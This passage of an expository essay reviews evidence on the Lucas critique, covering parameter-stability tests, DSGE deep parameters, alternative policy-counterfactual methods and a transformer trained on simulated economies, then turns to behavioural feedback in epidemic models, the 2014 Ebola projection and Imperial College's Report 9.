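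Most early results went against Lucas. Ericsson and Irons (1995), in *The Lucas Critique in Practice*, reviewed every article in the Social Science Citation Index that cited his paper and found virtually no empirical support for the critique, though most of those articles had not set out to test it. In their own example, British money demand (the relation between how much money people hold and variables such as interest rates), tests of super exogeneity went against the critique, as did tests in numerous other studies. A meta-analysis, *An empirical critique of the Lucas critique* (2000), found that support for the critique disappeared once it discounted models with a questionable specification, but this result depends on which models count as questionable.

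Estrella and Fuhrer (1999), in *Are "Deep" Parameters Stable?*, asked whether models with explicit expectations are more stable than older models without them. They used quarterly US data from 1966 to 1997 and one equation each for inflation, output and how the Federal Reserve sets its interest rate. In the forward-looking versions, inflation and output depend on their own expected future values, while the backward-looking versions contain only past values.

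The first task was to show that policy had changed. A rule estimated up to the third quarter of 1979, just before the Volcker announcement, had a typical error of 0.77 percentage points over that period and 1.85 afterwards. The formal tests gave much less clear results. One test for a break at that date gave a p-value (the probability of a statistic at least this large if nothing had changed) of 0.05 or 0.08, depending on the exact form of the rule, and another gave 0.20 or more. Tests that searched for the break date found nothing significant. If such tests can barely detect the most famous change in American monetary policy, their failure to detect smaller changes in household spending is weak evidence that none occurred.

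When Estrella and Fuhrer tested the inflation and output equations one at a time, they found little sign of instability in either the backward-looking or the forward-looking versions. The backward-looking equations fitted far better, explaining 81 per cent of the variation in inflation and 90 per cent of the variation in output, while the forward-looking equations explained none of the variation in either.

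They then estimated all three equations together, which gives a test more information, and let the policy rule change in 1979. The table gives the p-values for the hypothesis that the inflation and output equations did not change when the policy rule did.

| Model | 1966–79 against 1979–82 | 1966–79 against 1979–87 | 1966–79 against 1979–97 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backward-looking | 0.66 | 0.46 | 0.35 |
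| Forward-looking | below 0.001 | below 0.001 | below 0.001 |
| Forward-looking, with persistent shocks | 0.049 | 0.044 | 0.0015 |

On these figures, the forward-looking models, which were built to withstand a change of policy, were unstable, while the backward-looking models Lucas had warned about were stable. The details weaken both findings. In the simple forward-looking model, the rejection came entirely from the constants, and the slopes showed no significant change. This kind of model explains so little that its failure may reflect a poor description of expectations more than a problem with modeling expectations explicitly. For the version with persistent shocks, the p-value rose from 0.0015 to 0.11 when Estrella and Fuhrer replaced the textbook threshold with one simulated for samples of this size. When they searched for the date of the break, the backward-looking model also failed,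 with a p-value of about 0.02 at a break in 1983. There is good evidence that modeling expectations explicitly does not guarantee stable parameters, but weaker evidence that the backward-looking equations were stable.

### Small effects or weak tests

The power of a test is the probability that it detects a change that has happened. Economists can measure it in an artificial economy where they have changed the policy themselves, but not on historical data, because they don't know whether the parameters changed.

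Lindé (2001), in *Testing for the Lucas Critique*, examined the super exogeneity test using a real-business-cycle model, in which shocks to technology drive the economy's ups and downs. Policy changes substantially altered people's behaviour in the model, but the test could not detect this in small samples. If the same is true of real economies, the many failures to find the critique in the data are weak evidence against it.

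Rudebusch (2002), in *Assessing the Lucas Critique in Monetary Policy Models*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. He thought Lindé's model described actual economies poorly and its money supply rules were hard to interpret for much of the period. He based his own artificial economies on estimates for the United States, with people who look ahead to a modest, strong or extreme degree. He took three pairs of policy rules that other economists had estimated for the years before and after about 1980. Each artificial history had 120 quarters under the earlier rule and then 120 under the later one, and he assumed that people understood the new rule at once.

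Rudebusch then fitted backward-looking equations for inflation and output, as an economist who ignores expectations would, to 5,000 such histories for each combination and ran a Chow test at the correct date. The test would have rejected stability 5 per cent of the time if nothing had changed. The median rejection rate was 6 per cent and the highest was 15.8 per cent.

Taken alone, those figures would support Lindé, since the parameters had changed and the test nearly always failed to detect it. Rudebusch responded by examining the size of the change. Averaging over 5,000 histories removes nearly all the noise, and the average coefficients still differed little from one policy rule to another. The sum of the coefficients on past inflation, which measures inflation's persistence, varied by at most 0.18 across the rules. The fitted equations also responded to a shock in similar ways, so an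 adviser who used the old equations would have made only a small error. In the version he published in 2005, Rudebusch still judged it unlikely that low power explained the results.

The answer is convincing about slopes, but Rudebusch left the constants out of both his artificial economies and his fitted equations. He acknowledged that a lower inflation target would shift the constant in the inflation equation, and called this an obvious effect of the kind Lucas described. This is a location shift, the kind of change that harms forecasts most. He also found that the Lucas critique matters more if spending responds more strongly to interest rates.

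Lubik and Surico (2006), in *The Lucas Critique and the Stability of Empirical Models*, challenged how he modelled policy before 1980. Two of his estimated rules for that period raised the interest rate by less than one point for each point of inflation. This made his artificial economies unstable, so he set the response to 1.1 instead. Lubik and Surico kept a weak response of 0.4 and solved the model with a method that allows for it. In their artificial economy, the move to a stricter rule cut the typical size of fluctuations by 67 per cent for inflation and 42 per cent for output, roughly matching the decline in the United States after the early 1980s.

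The Chow test often misses a regime shift that also makes the economy less volatile. The statistic compares the change in fit with the average size of the errors over the whole sample, and the noisy early years dominate that average, so a change in the coefficients looks small beside it. In simulations with 82 quarters before the change and 61 after, the test detected the shift in the inflation and output equations no more than 10 per cent of the time. When Lubik and Surico scaled each period's data by its own typical error before testing, the detection rate rose about fivefold for both equations, although it remained unsatisfactory for output. On actual US data, the test indicated a change in the coefficients only after this correction. The correction made much less difference when they simulated a milder change, between two rules that both responded strongly to inflation.

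Even many studies that find no parameter shift are weak evidence of stability if their tests have low power. Suppose each test gives a false alarm 5 per cent of the time and detects a real shift 10 per cent of the time. The probability that ten independent studies all find nothing is 60 per cent if the parameters are stable and 35 per cent if they have shifted, so ten such results would barely favour stability. If the tests detected a real shift 50 per cent of the time, the probability of missing it in all ten studies would be 0.1 per cent, and the same results would be close to decisive.

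The dispute is still open. Vansteenberghe (2026), in *Seventy Years of Identifying the Phillips Curve and the Policy Rule*, presents the findings of Lindé, Rudebusch, and Estrella and Fuhrer without choosing between them. He adds a more recent argument by Michael McLeay and Silvana Tenreyro that the flattening of the Phillips curve plainly shows a change of policy. A central bank that raises interest rates whenever demand is strong removes most of the episodes in which inflation and employment rise together. This leaves supply shocks in the data, such as higher oil prices, which raise inflation and reduce employment. The fitted curve becomes flatter even though firms set prices exactly as before.

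If that account is right, a fitted relation changed because policy did, as Lucas warned, but the change could have happened without anyone revising a decision rule. The change is good evidence that reduced-form relations depend on policy, but it doesn't tell us anything about how strongly expectations respond.

The most defensible view is that the shifts in American monetary policy after 1979 probably changed the slopes of the usual equations less than Lucas's examples would suggest, though the early 1980s may be an exception. The tests don't support the same conclusion about the equations' constants.

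### Changes that have never occurred

Even a perfect test covers only changes that have already happened. In a 1983 passage that Vansteenberghe quotes, Engle and colleagues wrote that data can refute super exogeneity for past changes, but that for all changes it "must remain a conjecture until refuted". Estrella and Fuhrer likewise warn that stability across observed shifts does not ensure stability under new ones.

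Suppose the central bank in country A has moved the average interest rate five times, always between 3 and 8 per cent, and the sales equation has held each time. An economist with plenty of data could be confident about a sixth move to 7 per cent. Then the bank announces that it will publish its interest rate two years in advance. Buyers in A may have ignored future rates only because they had no way to predict them. With the rates published, they may start to behave like buyers in B. The five earlier changes provide no evidence about this, because buyers could not see future rates during any of them.

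More data of the same kind would make the estimates more precise but would not enlarge the class C. As with the method Sims proposed, someone still has to judge whether the new policy resembles the earlier ones.

Some responses never appear in the data. Vansteenberghe cites John Cochrane's argument about central banks and inflation. In the standard theory, prices stay stable because people believe the bank would react forcefully if inflation began to run away. As long as they believe this, inflation doesn't run away and the bank never has to react. The data therefore can't show how strong that reaction would have been, however many policy regimes they cover.

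## Models built on preferences and technology, and other proposed remedies

When no past policy resembles the one a government is considering, economists can try to work out from theory how people would respond. After Lucas's critique, most academic macroeconomists took this approach and built dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) models, in which households and firms choose the best plan open to them while random shocks disturb the economy. The parameters describe preferences, such as how willing people are to wait, and technology, such as how much an extra machine produces. Economists call these deep parameters and assume that they keep their values when policy changes.

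To test a policy, the economist specifies preferences, technology and a policy rule, solves for everyone's behaviour, then changes the rule and solves again. These models are still widely used. Guerrón-Quintana and Nason (2025), in *Bayesian Estimation of DSGE Models*, report continuing interest in them at universities and policy institutions.

### One household under two policy rules

Consider a household deciding how much to spend this quarter. A higher interest rate makes it more rewarding to wait, so its best plan satisfies

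c_t = E_t c_{t+1} − s·r_t

Spending c is the percentage deviation from its normal level, and the interest rate r is the deviation from its normal level in percentage points. E_t c_{t+1} is what the household now expects to spend next quarter. The deep parameter s measures how willing the household is to postpone spending for a better return. Inflation is constant to keep the example short.

The same equation holds next quarter and in every quarter after that. If the household expects its spending to return to normal eventually, substituting each equation into the one before gives

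c_t = −s·(r_t + E_t r_{t+1} + E_t r_{t+2} + …)

Spending today therefore depends on the whole expected path of interest rates, and the household needs a view of what the central bank will do. Suppose the bank's rule is to keep a fraction ρ of last quarter's deviation and add a random surprise. The expected rates then add up to r_t/(1 − ρ), and the household's decision rule is

c_t = −[s/(1 − ρ)]·r_t

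| | Old rule | New rule |
|---|---|---|
| s, a preference (held fixed) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| ρ, the bank's persistence (changed) | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Effect on spending of a one-point rise in the rate (calculated again) | −1 | −2.5 |

A regression of spending on the interest rate under the old rule gives −1, and an economist who kept using that figure would make the mistake Lucas described. An economist who knows s can calculate the new figure, −2.5, before the bank acts.

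The calculation is correct only if the household knows about the new rule and s stays at 0.5. If s fell to 0.2 at the same time, the true effect would be −1. The old regression would then be right by accident, and the DSGE model's estimate would be two and a half times the true effect.

Models in practical use have more terms. The best-known is the model of the US economy that Frank Smets and Raf Wouters, two central bank economists, published in 2007. Leaving out long-run growth and hours worked, its equation for household spending is

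c_t = [h/(1+h)]·c_{t−1} + [1/(1+h)]·E_t c_{t+1} − [(1−h)/(σ(1+h))]·(i_t − E_t π_{t+1} + b_t)

where i is the central bank's interest rate, π is inflation and b is a random shock. The deep parameters are h, the strength of habit, and σ, people's reluctance to move spending from one period to another. Smets and Wouters put h at 0.71 and σ at 1.39, according to a comparison by the statisticians McDonald and Shalizi (2022), in *Empirical Macroeconomics and DSGE Modeling in Statistical Perspective*. Those values give a weight of 0.42 on last quarter's spending, 0.58 on expected spending and 0.12 on the interest rate. All three weights stay the same when the central bank changes its rule, and only the expectations change.

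### Do the deep parameters stay the same?

Some parameters in these models are not clearly preferences or technology. Smets and Wouters, like many others, follow the economist Guillermo Calvo in assuming that a firm can reconsider its price in any given quarter only with a fixed probability. In practice, that probability may depend on inflation, because a firm that leaves its price alone for a year loses far more when inflation is 12 per cent than when it is 2 per cent.

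Fernández-Villaverde and Rubio-Ramírez (2007), in *How Structural Are Structural Parameters?*, estimated a DSGE model on 184 quarters of US data and let one parameter at a time drift. People in the model know that the parameter drifts and plan accordingly. The central bank's response to inflation changed a great deal. For each point of inflation, it raised the interest rate by little more than one point in the 1950s and 1960s, but by as much as six points in one quarter of the early 1980s. This change is not evidence against a DSGE model, which allows the policy rule to change.

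The pricing parameters caused the trouble. The estimated time between a firm's price decisions shortened as inflation rose in the late 1960s and the 1970s, then lengthened again as inflation came down. Wages also became less rigid in the 1970s, although those estimates are noisier.

A shift like this can matter a lot. In the simplest models with Calvo's device, the response of inflation to firms' costs is proportional to

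(1 − θ)(1 − βθ)/θ

where θ is the probability that a firm can't reconsider its price this quarter and β, about 0.99, discounts the future. If firms reconsider once a year on average, θ is 0.75 and the expression equals 0.086. If they reconsider twice a year, it equals 0.505, nearly six times as much. An economist who estimated θ in quiet years and held it fixed would badly underestimate inflation once firms began to change their prices more often.

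Fernández-Villaverde and Rubio-Ramírez acknowledge that their estimates are imprecise, that they left out energy prices, and that they held the typical size of the shocks constant, so a period of larger shocks could look like a change in θ. The drift is good evidence that the model describes pricing wrongly, but it doesn't identify the cause. They suggest models in which a firm pays a cost to change its price and does so when the change is worth it. These models recalculate the frequency of price changes for each policy, and the cost becomes the parameter that has to stay fixed.

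The search for deeper parameters could continue indefinitely, since even the cost of changing prices may depend on technology or competition. The economist Leonid Hurwicz pointed out in 1962, as Fernández-Villaverde and Rubio-Ramírez note, that structure is "relative to the domain of modifications anticipated". A parameter can stay the same after a small change in interest rates but change after a move to 12 per cent inflation.

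Deep parameters can also fail to stay constant when every individual's preferences are fixed. Most estimated DSGE models replace the whole population with one representative household. *Labor-Market Heterogeneity, Aggregation, and the Lucas Critique* (Chang, Kim and Schorfheide, 2010; revised version published in 2013) tested how this affects the parameters.

They simulated an economy in which households have identical preferences but differ in productivity and savings. Each household either works a third of its time or doesn't work at all, and can borrow at most about half a year's average earnings. They then fitted a representative-household model to the totals for output, consumption and employment, as if these were national statistics. In the main version, the government taxes labour income at 29 per cent and capital income at 35 per cent, as in the United States in 1984. They repeated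 the exercise under five other policies, including a labour tax of 22 per cent and a capital tax of 47 per cent, with the same preferences and random shocks.

The parameter that matters most for tax policy is the elasticity of labour supply, which measures how strongly hours of work respond to a temporary change in pay. Chang and colleagues had set it at 0.4 for each household, but the estimates for the representative household were between 2.0 and 2.3. The estimated elasticity, average productivity and the model's implied long-run interest rate all changed with the tax policy, by enough that the 90 per cent ranges for these estimates did not overlap.

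Total employment depends on how many households are close to taking a job. Suppose one tax cut brings 4 per cent of households into work, and a second cut of the same size brings in only 2 per cent because fewer were close to taking a job. The representative household appears to have become less interested in work, although no actual household's preferences have changed. Average productivity falls as employment rises because the new workers are less productive than those already working.

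When Chang and colleagues used estimates from the 1984 policy to predict the effects of the other policies, the errors were substantially larger than the model's margin for parameter uncertainty. There was no sign of this problem in the simulated data, which the representative-household model fitted far better than a vector autoregression did on economists' usual comparison. On real US data, the same comparison strongly favours the vector autoregression, so the model's flaws are easier to detect.

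The damage depends on the question the model is used to answer, however. Chang and colleagues describe an experiment in which Timothy Cogley and Takeshi Yagihashi simulated an economy where firms pay a cost to change their prices. They then fitted a Calvo model, in which firms have a fixed probability of being able to change their prices, to the results. Some of the supposedly deep parameters changed with monetary policy, but the policies that the fitted model recommended still worked well in the simulated economy.

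The random shocks in a DSGE model must also be invariant to policy, because the economist assumes that the same shocks will arrive under the new policy. In *New Keynesian Models: Not Yet Useful for Policy Analysis* (2009), V. V. Chari, Patrick Kehoe and Ellen McGrattan argued that several shocks in the Smets-Wouters model do not meet this condition. One of them raises wages above the level that the rest of the model can explain. It could represent unions gaining power to push up pay, or people placing a higher value on leisure. The equations are the same in both cases, so economists can't tell from the data which is the cause. But the government should try to prevent the resulting fall in employment if the cause is union power, and not if people want more free time.

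Estimated shocks may also reflect a model's own errors. In an experiment by Chang and colleagues, the fitted model attributed more than a third of the variation in hours worked to preference shocks, although the simulated economy had none. The model's error about the population appeared as a random disturbance. The estimated behaviour of these shocks also varied with tax policy, so an economist who used the same estimates under a new policy would be making the mistake that the deep parameters were meant to prevent.

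### The forecasting record

Smets and Wouters had reported that their model forecast about as well as good statistical alternatives. In *How Useful Are Estimated DSGE Model Forecasts for Central Bankers?* (2010), Rochelle Edge and Refet Gürkaynak tested this claim using only the data available when each forecast would have been made. The model forecast about as well as the Federal Reserve's staff and statistical models, but all the forecasts were poor, explaining little of the actual movement in inflation and growth.

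Edge and Gürkaynak thought this was little evidence for or against the model. In the period they studied, the Federal Reserve kept inflation steady. A central bank that offsets every predictable rise in inflation leaves only the unpredictable ones in the data, so even a perfect model would forecast badly. Many wrong models would do just as badly, so Edge and Gürkaynak concluded that forecasts from those calm years are a poor way to judge a model. McDonald and Shalizi cite this study as proof that DSGE models forecast badly and add that vector autoregressions do much better, but Edge and Gürkaynak had found that the alternatives forecast just as badly.

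In 2013, Gürkaynak, Burçin Kısacıkoğlu and Barbara Rossi compared forecasting methods and found that none was consistently the most accurate. For output growth, simple equations using only the variable's own past values were usually best at short horizons, and the Smets-Wouters model was usually best at long ones. For inflation the reverse was true, and the ranking changed over time.

The financial crisis of 2008 was a harder test, because the standard models had no banking system that could fail. In 2015 Marco Del Negro, Marc Giannoni and Frank Schorfheide showed that a type of DSGE model available before the crisis, with a financial sector, predicted the sharp fall in output once it included the jump in borrowing costs of late 2008. It also correctly predicted only a modest fall in inflation. This is fair evidence that the mechanism was right, but weaker evidence about forecasting, because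 the researchers chose the model knowing which mechanism had mattered, and the prediction came after the financial stress had begun.

Location shifts can harm a DSGE model's forecasts, as they can any other model's. Its long-run growth rate and inflation target are parameters, and its forecasts return towards them, as the Bank of England's forecasts did in 2021–23. Solving for behaviour again does not help if nobody has noticed a shift in something the model treats as fixed.

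### Can anyone estimate the parameters?

Even a perfectly invariant parameter can be useless if the data contain little information about its value. McDonald and Shalizi proposed two simple tests for this problem and applied them to the Smets-Wouters model. Errors in their code affected all the published numbers, so the results below illustrate what the tests measure but are not reliable findings.

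In the first test, they chose a set of parameters to treat as true, simulated a long history from them and tried to recover them from the simulated data. They started with 25 years of data and increased it to 275, repeating this 100 times. Their forecasts stopped improving after about a century of data. Many parameters settled on the correct values, but others settled on wrong ones or never settled. The estimate of the labour supply parameter was about 93 per cent too low.

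In the second test, McDonald and Shalizi mislabelled the model's data, for instance by entering wages as inflation and inflation as consumption. If the equations describe real mechanisms, this should ruin the forecasts. The model uses seven series, which can be mislabelled in 5,039 ways. They fitted each version to 200 quarters of US data, up to 2006, and forecast the next 51. About 38 per cent of the mislabelled versions had smaller forecast errors on average than the correct one. But only 8 per cent did better on a measure that also takes account of the forecast's stated uncertainty, and none fitted the first 200 quarters better. Even taken at face value, the evidence against the model was therefore mixed.

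An economist who checked the code soon found that it multiplied each simulated shock by its standard deviation twice. A standard deviation of 0.44 therefore became 0.19 in the simulated economy, and one of 0.15 became 0.02. The code also tied the central bank's response to inflation to an unrelated parameter for firms' fixed costs. In a December 2022 update to *Your Favorite DSGE Sucks*, his post announcing the paper, Shalizi (2022) confirmed that bugs affected every number and that everything would have to be rerun. He remained confident in the general pattern because an older DSGE model had behaved the same way with standard software. By July 2026 the post still gave no corrected results.

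Users of Dynare, the program most economists use for these models, raised other objections in a forum thread that shares the paper's title, *Empirical Macroeconomics and DSGE Modeling in Statistical Perspective*. One replied that similar exercises by other economists had recovered the parameters well. Another pointed out that modellers already know some parameters are hard to estimate, so they set those in advance using other evidence.

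The second reply is reasonable, but it relies on that other evidence. A parameter that barely affects forecasts under the present policy may affect them greatly under another. The weights on this year's and last year's income in the two-equation model had the same problem.

McDonald and Shalizi also report that, in the first test, errors in some deep parameters accompanied errors in the estimated policy rule, and they present this as a reason to doubt that the model escapes the Lucas critique. Unlike Chang and colleagues and Cogley and Yagihashi, however, they never changed the true policy rule, so they didn't test invariance.

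### Keeping some theory and relaxing the rest

Many central banks use semi-structural models, which take long-run relationships from theory but use data to estimate how quickly people move towards them. The Federal Reserve's staff have used one called FRB/US since 1996. They can run it assuming either that people forecast with a small statistical model estimated from past data, or that people's forecasts match those of FRB/US.

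In the earlier example, the central bank changes the persistence of interest-rate deviations from 0.5 to 0.8. A household that forecasts from past data still expects half of each deviation to remain next quarter, so a one-point rise in the interest rate lowers its spending by 1 per cent. If it forecasts with the correct new rule, its spending falls by 2.5 per cent. A policymaker can compare the two results to see how much depends on expectations, which is useful when nobody knows how quickly people will learn. A modeller who uses rational expectations still has to assume that the estimated speeds of adjustment will survive the new policy, although they come from the same past data that Lucas distrusted.

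Agent-based models do not assume that people find the best plan. The modeller writes simple rules for a large number of households, firms and banks, lets them trade, and adds up the results. In 2023 Sebastian Poledna and several co-authors published a model of the Austrian economy with millions of such agents. Its forecasts were competitive with those of a vector autoregression and a DSGE model, which earlier agent-based models had not achieved.

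These models avoid the error that Chang and colleagues found, because they don't replace the population with one household. Their weak point is the rules that agents follow. If households always forecast income by extending its recent trend, the government can fool them forever, as it could fool the people who closed half the gap between their inflation forecast and actual inflation each year. Some modellers let agents drop a rule that has performed badly and copy a better one. But the list of available rules and the speed of switching are still fixed, and modellers can learn little about either from data from a calm period.

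A statistical model can also let its coefficients change over time. Bormetti and Corsi (2022), in *A Lucas Critique Compliant SVAR model with Observation-driven Time-varying Parameters*, note that Lucas described the econometric problem as estimating the function θ(λ), and they try to estimate something like it directly. After each month's data, their method adjusts the coefficients in the direction that would have made those data more likely. A shock therefore affects the economy directly and also changes how the economy responds from then on. Using monthly US data on inflation, economic activity and interest rates, they found that the coefficients varied.

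Their method replaces fixed coefficients with a fixed way of updating them, which has to remain valid under the new policy. Like Hendry's robust devices, it adapts only after new data come in, so it can't predict the effect of a rule a central bank has just announced.

### Policy effects from estimated shocks

Alisdair McKay and Christian Wolf proposed a way to compare policy rules without choosing a particular model of households and firms. Their 2023 paper, *What Can Time-Series Evidence Tell Us About Policy Counterfactuals?*, starts from two sets of equations. One describes the private sector and the other is the policy rule. In outline,

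P(x, z, ε) = 0

R(x, z, ν) = 0

where x is the current and expected path of variables such as inflation and output, z is the current and expected path of the policy instrument, ε is the ordinary shocks and ν is the surprises in policy. The invariance condition is that no parameter of R appears in P. The policy rule may affect private behaviour only by changing the path of the instrument that people expect. Both sets of equations must also be linear.

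Under these conditions, an economist can build the effect of a new rule out of the effects of past surprises. Suppose that after a rise in oil prices the present rule raises interest rates by one point this year and one point next year, and inflation is 2 points higher than it would otherwise have been. The proposed rule would leave rates alone. From past data the economist has measured the effects of two kinds of surprise:

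- An immediate rise of one point, of which half remains next year, lowers inflation by 0.4 points.
- An announcement today that rates will be one point higher next year, with no change this year, lowers inflation by 0.2 points.

Subtracting the first surprise and half of the second removes the rate rises in both years, so inflation under the new rule is 2 + 0.4 + 0.1, or 2.5 points higher. The economist did not have to estimate households' preferences. Because people learn of both surprises at the start, their expectations match the path the new rule produces.

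The household in the first example satisfies the invariance condition because the bank's persistence ρ affects its spending only through expected interest rates. Lucas's suppliers do not satisfy it, because a more erratic policy changes how they respond to any given path. McKay and Wolf acknowledge that their result excludes models of this kind.

In practice, economists can identify only a few kinds of policy surprise, but a rule that covers five years of quarterly decisions requires about twenty. They can instead use a new surprise each quarter to keep the interest rate on the chosen path. Wang (2026), in *Local projections identify the same policy counterfactuals as empirical and structural models*, shows how to do this with ordinary regressions. He finds that if the Federal Reserve had started raising interest rates in November 2021 instead of February 2022, inflation would have been lower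 and the contraction in output deeper and more persistent.

This version assumes that people are surprised every time. Wang warns that it is least credible when the surprises are large, persistent and all in one direction, because people would then conclude that the policy had changed, as they did under Leeper and Zha's slow stimulus.

Linearity is another limit. A related method that Martin Beraja published in 2023 also applies only to models that linear equations approximate well. He found that many such models that fit the data equally well under the old policy also make matching predictions about the new one. The linear approximation is reasonable for moderate movements around normal conditions, but it requires a four-point surprise to have four times the effect of a one-point surprise. That no longer holds if firms start to change their prices more often when inflation is high, and the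 measured effects will then mislead even if people understand the new rule perfectly.

### Neural networks trained on simulated economies

A neural network can learn nonlinear relationships, but the real economy provides very few policy changes to learn from. In *Can a Transformer “Learn” Economic Relationships?*, Arpit Gupta and Imas avoided this shortage by simulating data from a standard small DSGE model with many different parameter values, including different policy rules. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind large language models, on this data and tested it on parameter values they had left out.

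Over 50 periods, the network's predictions for output, inflation and the interest rate stayed close to the simulated values, but it underestimated the most extreme movements. A linear regression on past values had a mean squared error about ten times the network's. The network was less accurate at tracing the effect of a single shock. It usually got the initial direction right and the rough size later on. In between, its predictions fluctuated too much and sometimes had the wrong sign.

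After comments from readers, Gupta and Imas added that the network had received the parameters and random shocks as inputs, so the comparison with the regression was unequal. An economist with the same information could have solved the model exactly. In their second experiment, the network received only the observed series and clearly beat a Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating hidden variables from noisy data. This better tests whether a network can recognise a new regime from its effects, although the regimes still came from the same family of economies.

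Here the economist assumes that the real economy behaves like one of the simulated ones and that the new policy lies within the range used for training. Gupta and Imas do not claim that the results extend to an economy whose relationships change entirely. If policy can't affect how likely each simulated firm is to reconsider its price, the network has no examples from which to learn that real firms might respond differently at 12 per cent inflation.

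Training on actual data would remove that assumption, but McDonald and Shalizi had only 251 usable quarters for the United States, which included a handful of changes in monetary policy. An economist could instead train the network on several competing types of model, including some in which price changes respond to inflation. Its predictions would then depend less on any single theory, but the economist would still have to choose which theories to include.

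## Epidemic models when people change their behaviour

Economists have only a handful of policy changes to learn from, and people may take years to respond to each one. In an epidemic, people respond within weeks, and health agencies publish new figures every day or week. People also respond to the event the modeller is trying to forecast. When deaths rise, people stay at home, which slows the rise.

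### The susceptible-infected-recovered model

The susceptible-infected-recovered (SIR) model divides the population into three groups. Let s be the share of people who can still catch the disease, i the share who are infectious, and r the share who have recovered and are immune. Then

ds/dt = −β·s·i

di/dt = β·s·i − γ·i

dr/dt = γ·i

Here β is the number of people one infectious person would infect per day if everyone else were susceptible, and γ is the share of infectious people who recover each day. If β is 0.5 and people stay infectious for five days on average, γ is 0.2 and each early case infects β/γ = 2.5 others. Epidemiologists call this ratio the basic reproduction number, R₀.

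Infections grow as long as each case infects more than one other person, which means as long as 2.5 × s is above 1. They peak when s has fallen to 0.4. At that moment

i = 1 − (1 + ln R₀)/R₀ = 0.23

so about 23 per cent of the population is infectious at once. Those people go on to infect others, and the epidemic continues well past its peak. The share s∞ that never catches the disease satisfies

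−ln(s∞) = R₀ × (1 − s∞)

a relation that *Importance of suppression and mitigation measures in managing COVID-19 outbreaks* (2020) used to check its simulations. With R₀ at 2.5, s∞ is 0.11, so 89 per cent of people catch the disease in total.

The parameter β depends on both biology (how easily the virus spreads) and behaviour (how many people each person meets). The 89 per cent figure is right only if people keep meeting as usual while nearly a quarter of the population is infectious.

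### How caution produces plateaus and waves

Suppose instead that people meet less often when they hear of more deaths. Let D be daily deaths per million people, and multiply β by

1/(1 + D)

In a model where people cut their contacts by a factor of 1 + D, with D the daily deaths per million, one death halves contacts and three cut them to a quarter. While nearly everyone is still susceptible, each case infects 2.5/(1 + D) others, which equals 1 when D is 1.5. Infections grow when D is below 1.5 and shrink when it is above, and people relax as deaths fall, so the curve flattens into a plateau. Immunity contributes almost nothing to this flattening. If one infection in a hundred is fatal, the plateau is 150 new infections a day per million people, or about 5 per cent of the population a year.

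However, deaths come some weeks after the infections that cause them. The table compares people who somehow respond immediately to new infections with people who respond to the deaths that follow three weeks later. Each case infects others after one week, and the figures don't account for immunity.

| Week | New infections a day per million, immediate response | The same, response to deaths three weeks later |
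|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 46 | 61 |
| 4 | 110 | 334 |
| 6 | 142 | 1,038 |
| 8 | 149 | 605 |
| 10 | 150 | 43 |
| 12 | 150 | 3 |
| 14 | 150 | 5 |
| 16 | 150 | 27 |

In the last column, infections reach seven times the plateau before people see the deaths that frighten them. Infections then collapse, while deaths stay high for weeks. Once deaths have fallen, people go out again and a second wave begins. Only about 3 per cent of the population catches the disease in the first wave. Real waves also come from seasons, new variants and government measures, so a second wave in the data doesn't prove that people reacted late.

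Fitting the basic model to the first few weeks of an epidemic gives a correct estimate of R₀ and a good forecast for the next week. The same model also predicts that 89 per cent of people will catch the disease, which is too high if people reduce their contacts as it spreads. The old line relating inflation to unemployment was similarly exactly right in the first year of the new policy but failed later.

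### The Ebola projection of 2014

In September 2014 an Ebola epidemic was growing fast in Liberia and Sierra Leone. Modellers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) built a spreadsheet model that sorted patients by whether they were in a treatment unit, isolated at home or not isolated. Meltzer, Atkins and colleagues (2014), in *Estimating the Future Number of Cases in the Ebola Epidemic*, used it to estimate that the two countries would have about 550,000 cases by 20 January 2015, or 1.4 million after correcting for unreported cases. The forecast was conditional on there being no additional interventions and no changes in community behaviour, such as safer burials.

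The headline of International Business Times' *Ebola Virus Outbreak 2014* (2014) presented the larger number as a prediction for January. The article stated the condition in its first sentence and also reported that the CDC's director doubted the worst case would happen. Meltzer and colleagues had called the higher figures very unlikely once promised aid arrived. They also warned that growth could change if people spontaneously changed how they buried the dead or had contact with the sick, and that it might be better to project no more than about three months ahead.

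CDC's *Updating the Estimates of the Future Number of Cases* (2015) compares the projection with the reported cases up to 27 December 2014, without the correction for underreporting.

| Country | Projected cases | Reported cases |
|---|---|---|
| Liberia | about 226,000 | 8,012 |
| Sierra Leone | about 7,600 | 9,409 |

The Liberian figure was 28 times too high as a forecast, although the model had been within 9 per cent of the reported total in each country about two weeks after its data ended. Small differences in growth rate lead to very large differences in case numbers over a few months. Meltzer and colleagues put the doubling time of Liberian cases at 15 to 20 days. If the 2,618 cases the model gave for 9 September doubled steadily, they would reach about 114,000 by 27 December with a doubling time of 20 days and about 400,000 with one of 15 days.

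The outcome in Liberia can't show whether the CDC's projection was wrong, because the projection assumed no new interventions or changes in behaviour, and both occurred. Treatment units opened, burial practices changed and weekly cases fell from about 600 in mid-September to between 100 and 150 by late December. Even if the model had been perfect, Liberia would have ended far below the projected 226,000 cases. The projection didn't start the decline, since weekly cases had already peaked when the CDC published it, but it may have helped to bring in the aid that came later.

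Sierra Leone is a better test. If extra interventions and greater caution only reduce cases, a projection without them should be an upper limit. Reported cases exceeded the projection by almost a quarter, so either the model's growth rate was too low, reporting had improved, or conditions in the country had worsened.

Meltzer and colleagues also simulated a rise in the share of patients in treatment units or safe isolation to 70 per cent by late December. In that scenario the epidemic was almost over by 20 January. Since another scenario reached 1.4 million cases, nearly any outcome would have fallen between the two.

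### Report 9

On 16 March 2020, Neil Ferguson's group at Imperial College London published *Report 9*, the best-known projection of the COVID-19 pandemic (Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues, 2020). The group simulated the epidemic in Great Britain and the United States under different sets of measures. The baseline scenario assumed that governments took no measures and people did not change their behaviour on their own, which Ferguson and colleagues called unlikely. In that simulation, about 510,000 people died in Great Britain and 2.2 million in the United States.

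With measures meant to slow the epidemic without stopping it, projected deaths were about 250,000 in Britain and 1.1 to 1.2 million in the United States. *Scaling COVID-19 against inequalities* gives the range for Britain as 410,000 to 550,000 deaths without measures and 5,600 to 48,000 under the strongest measures.

The report's wording made the condition easy to miss. *Should infectious disease modelling research be subject to ethics review?* quotes the report's phrases "we would predict" and "we predict", and describes how newspapers repeated the numbers the day after what one account called a "jaw-dropping press briefing".

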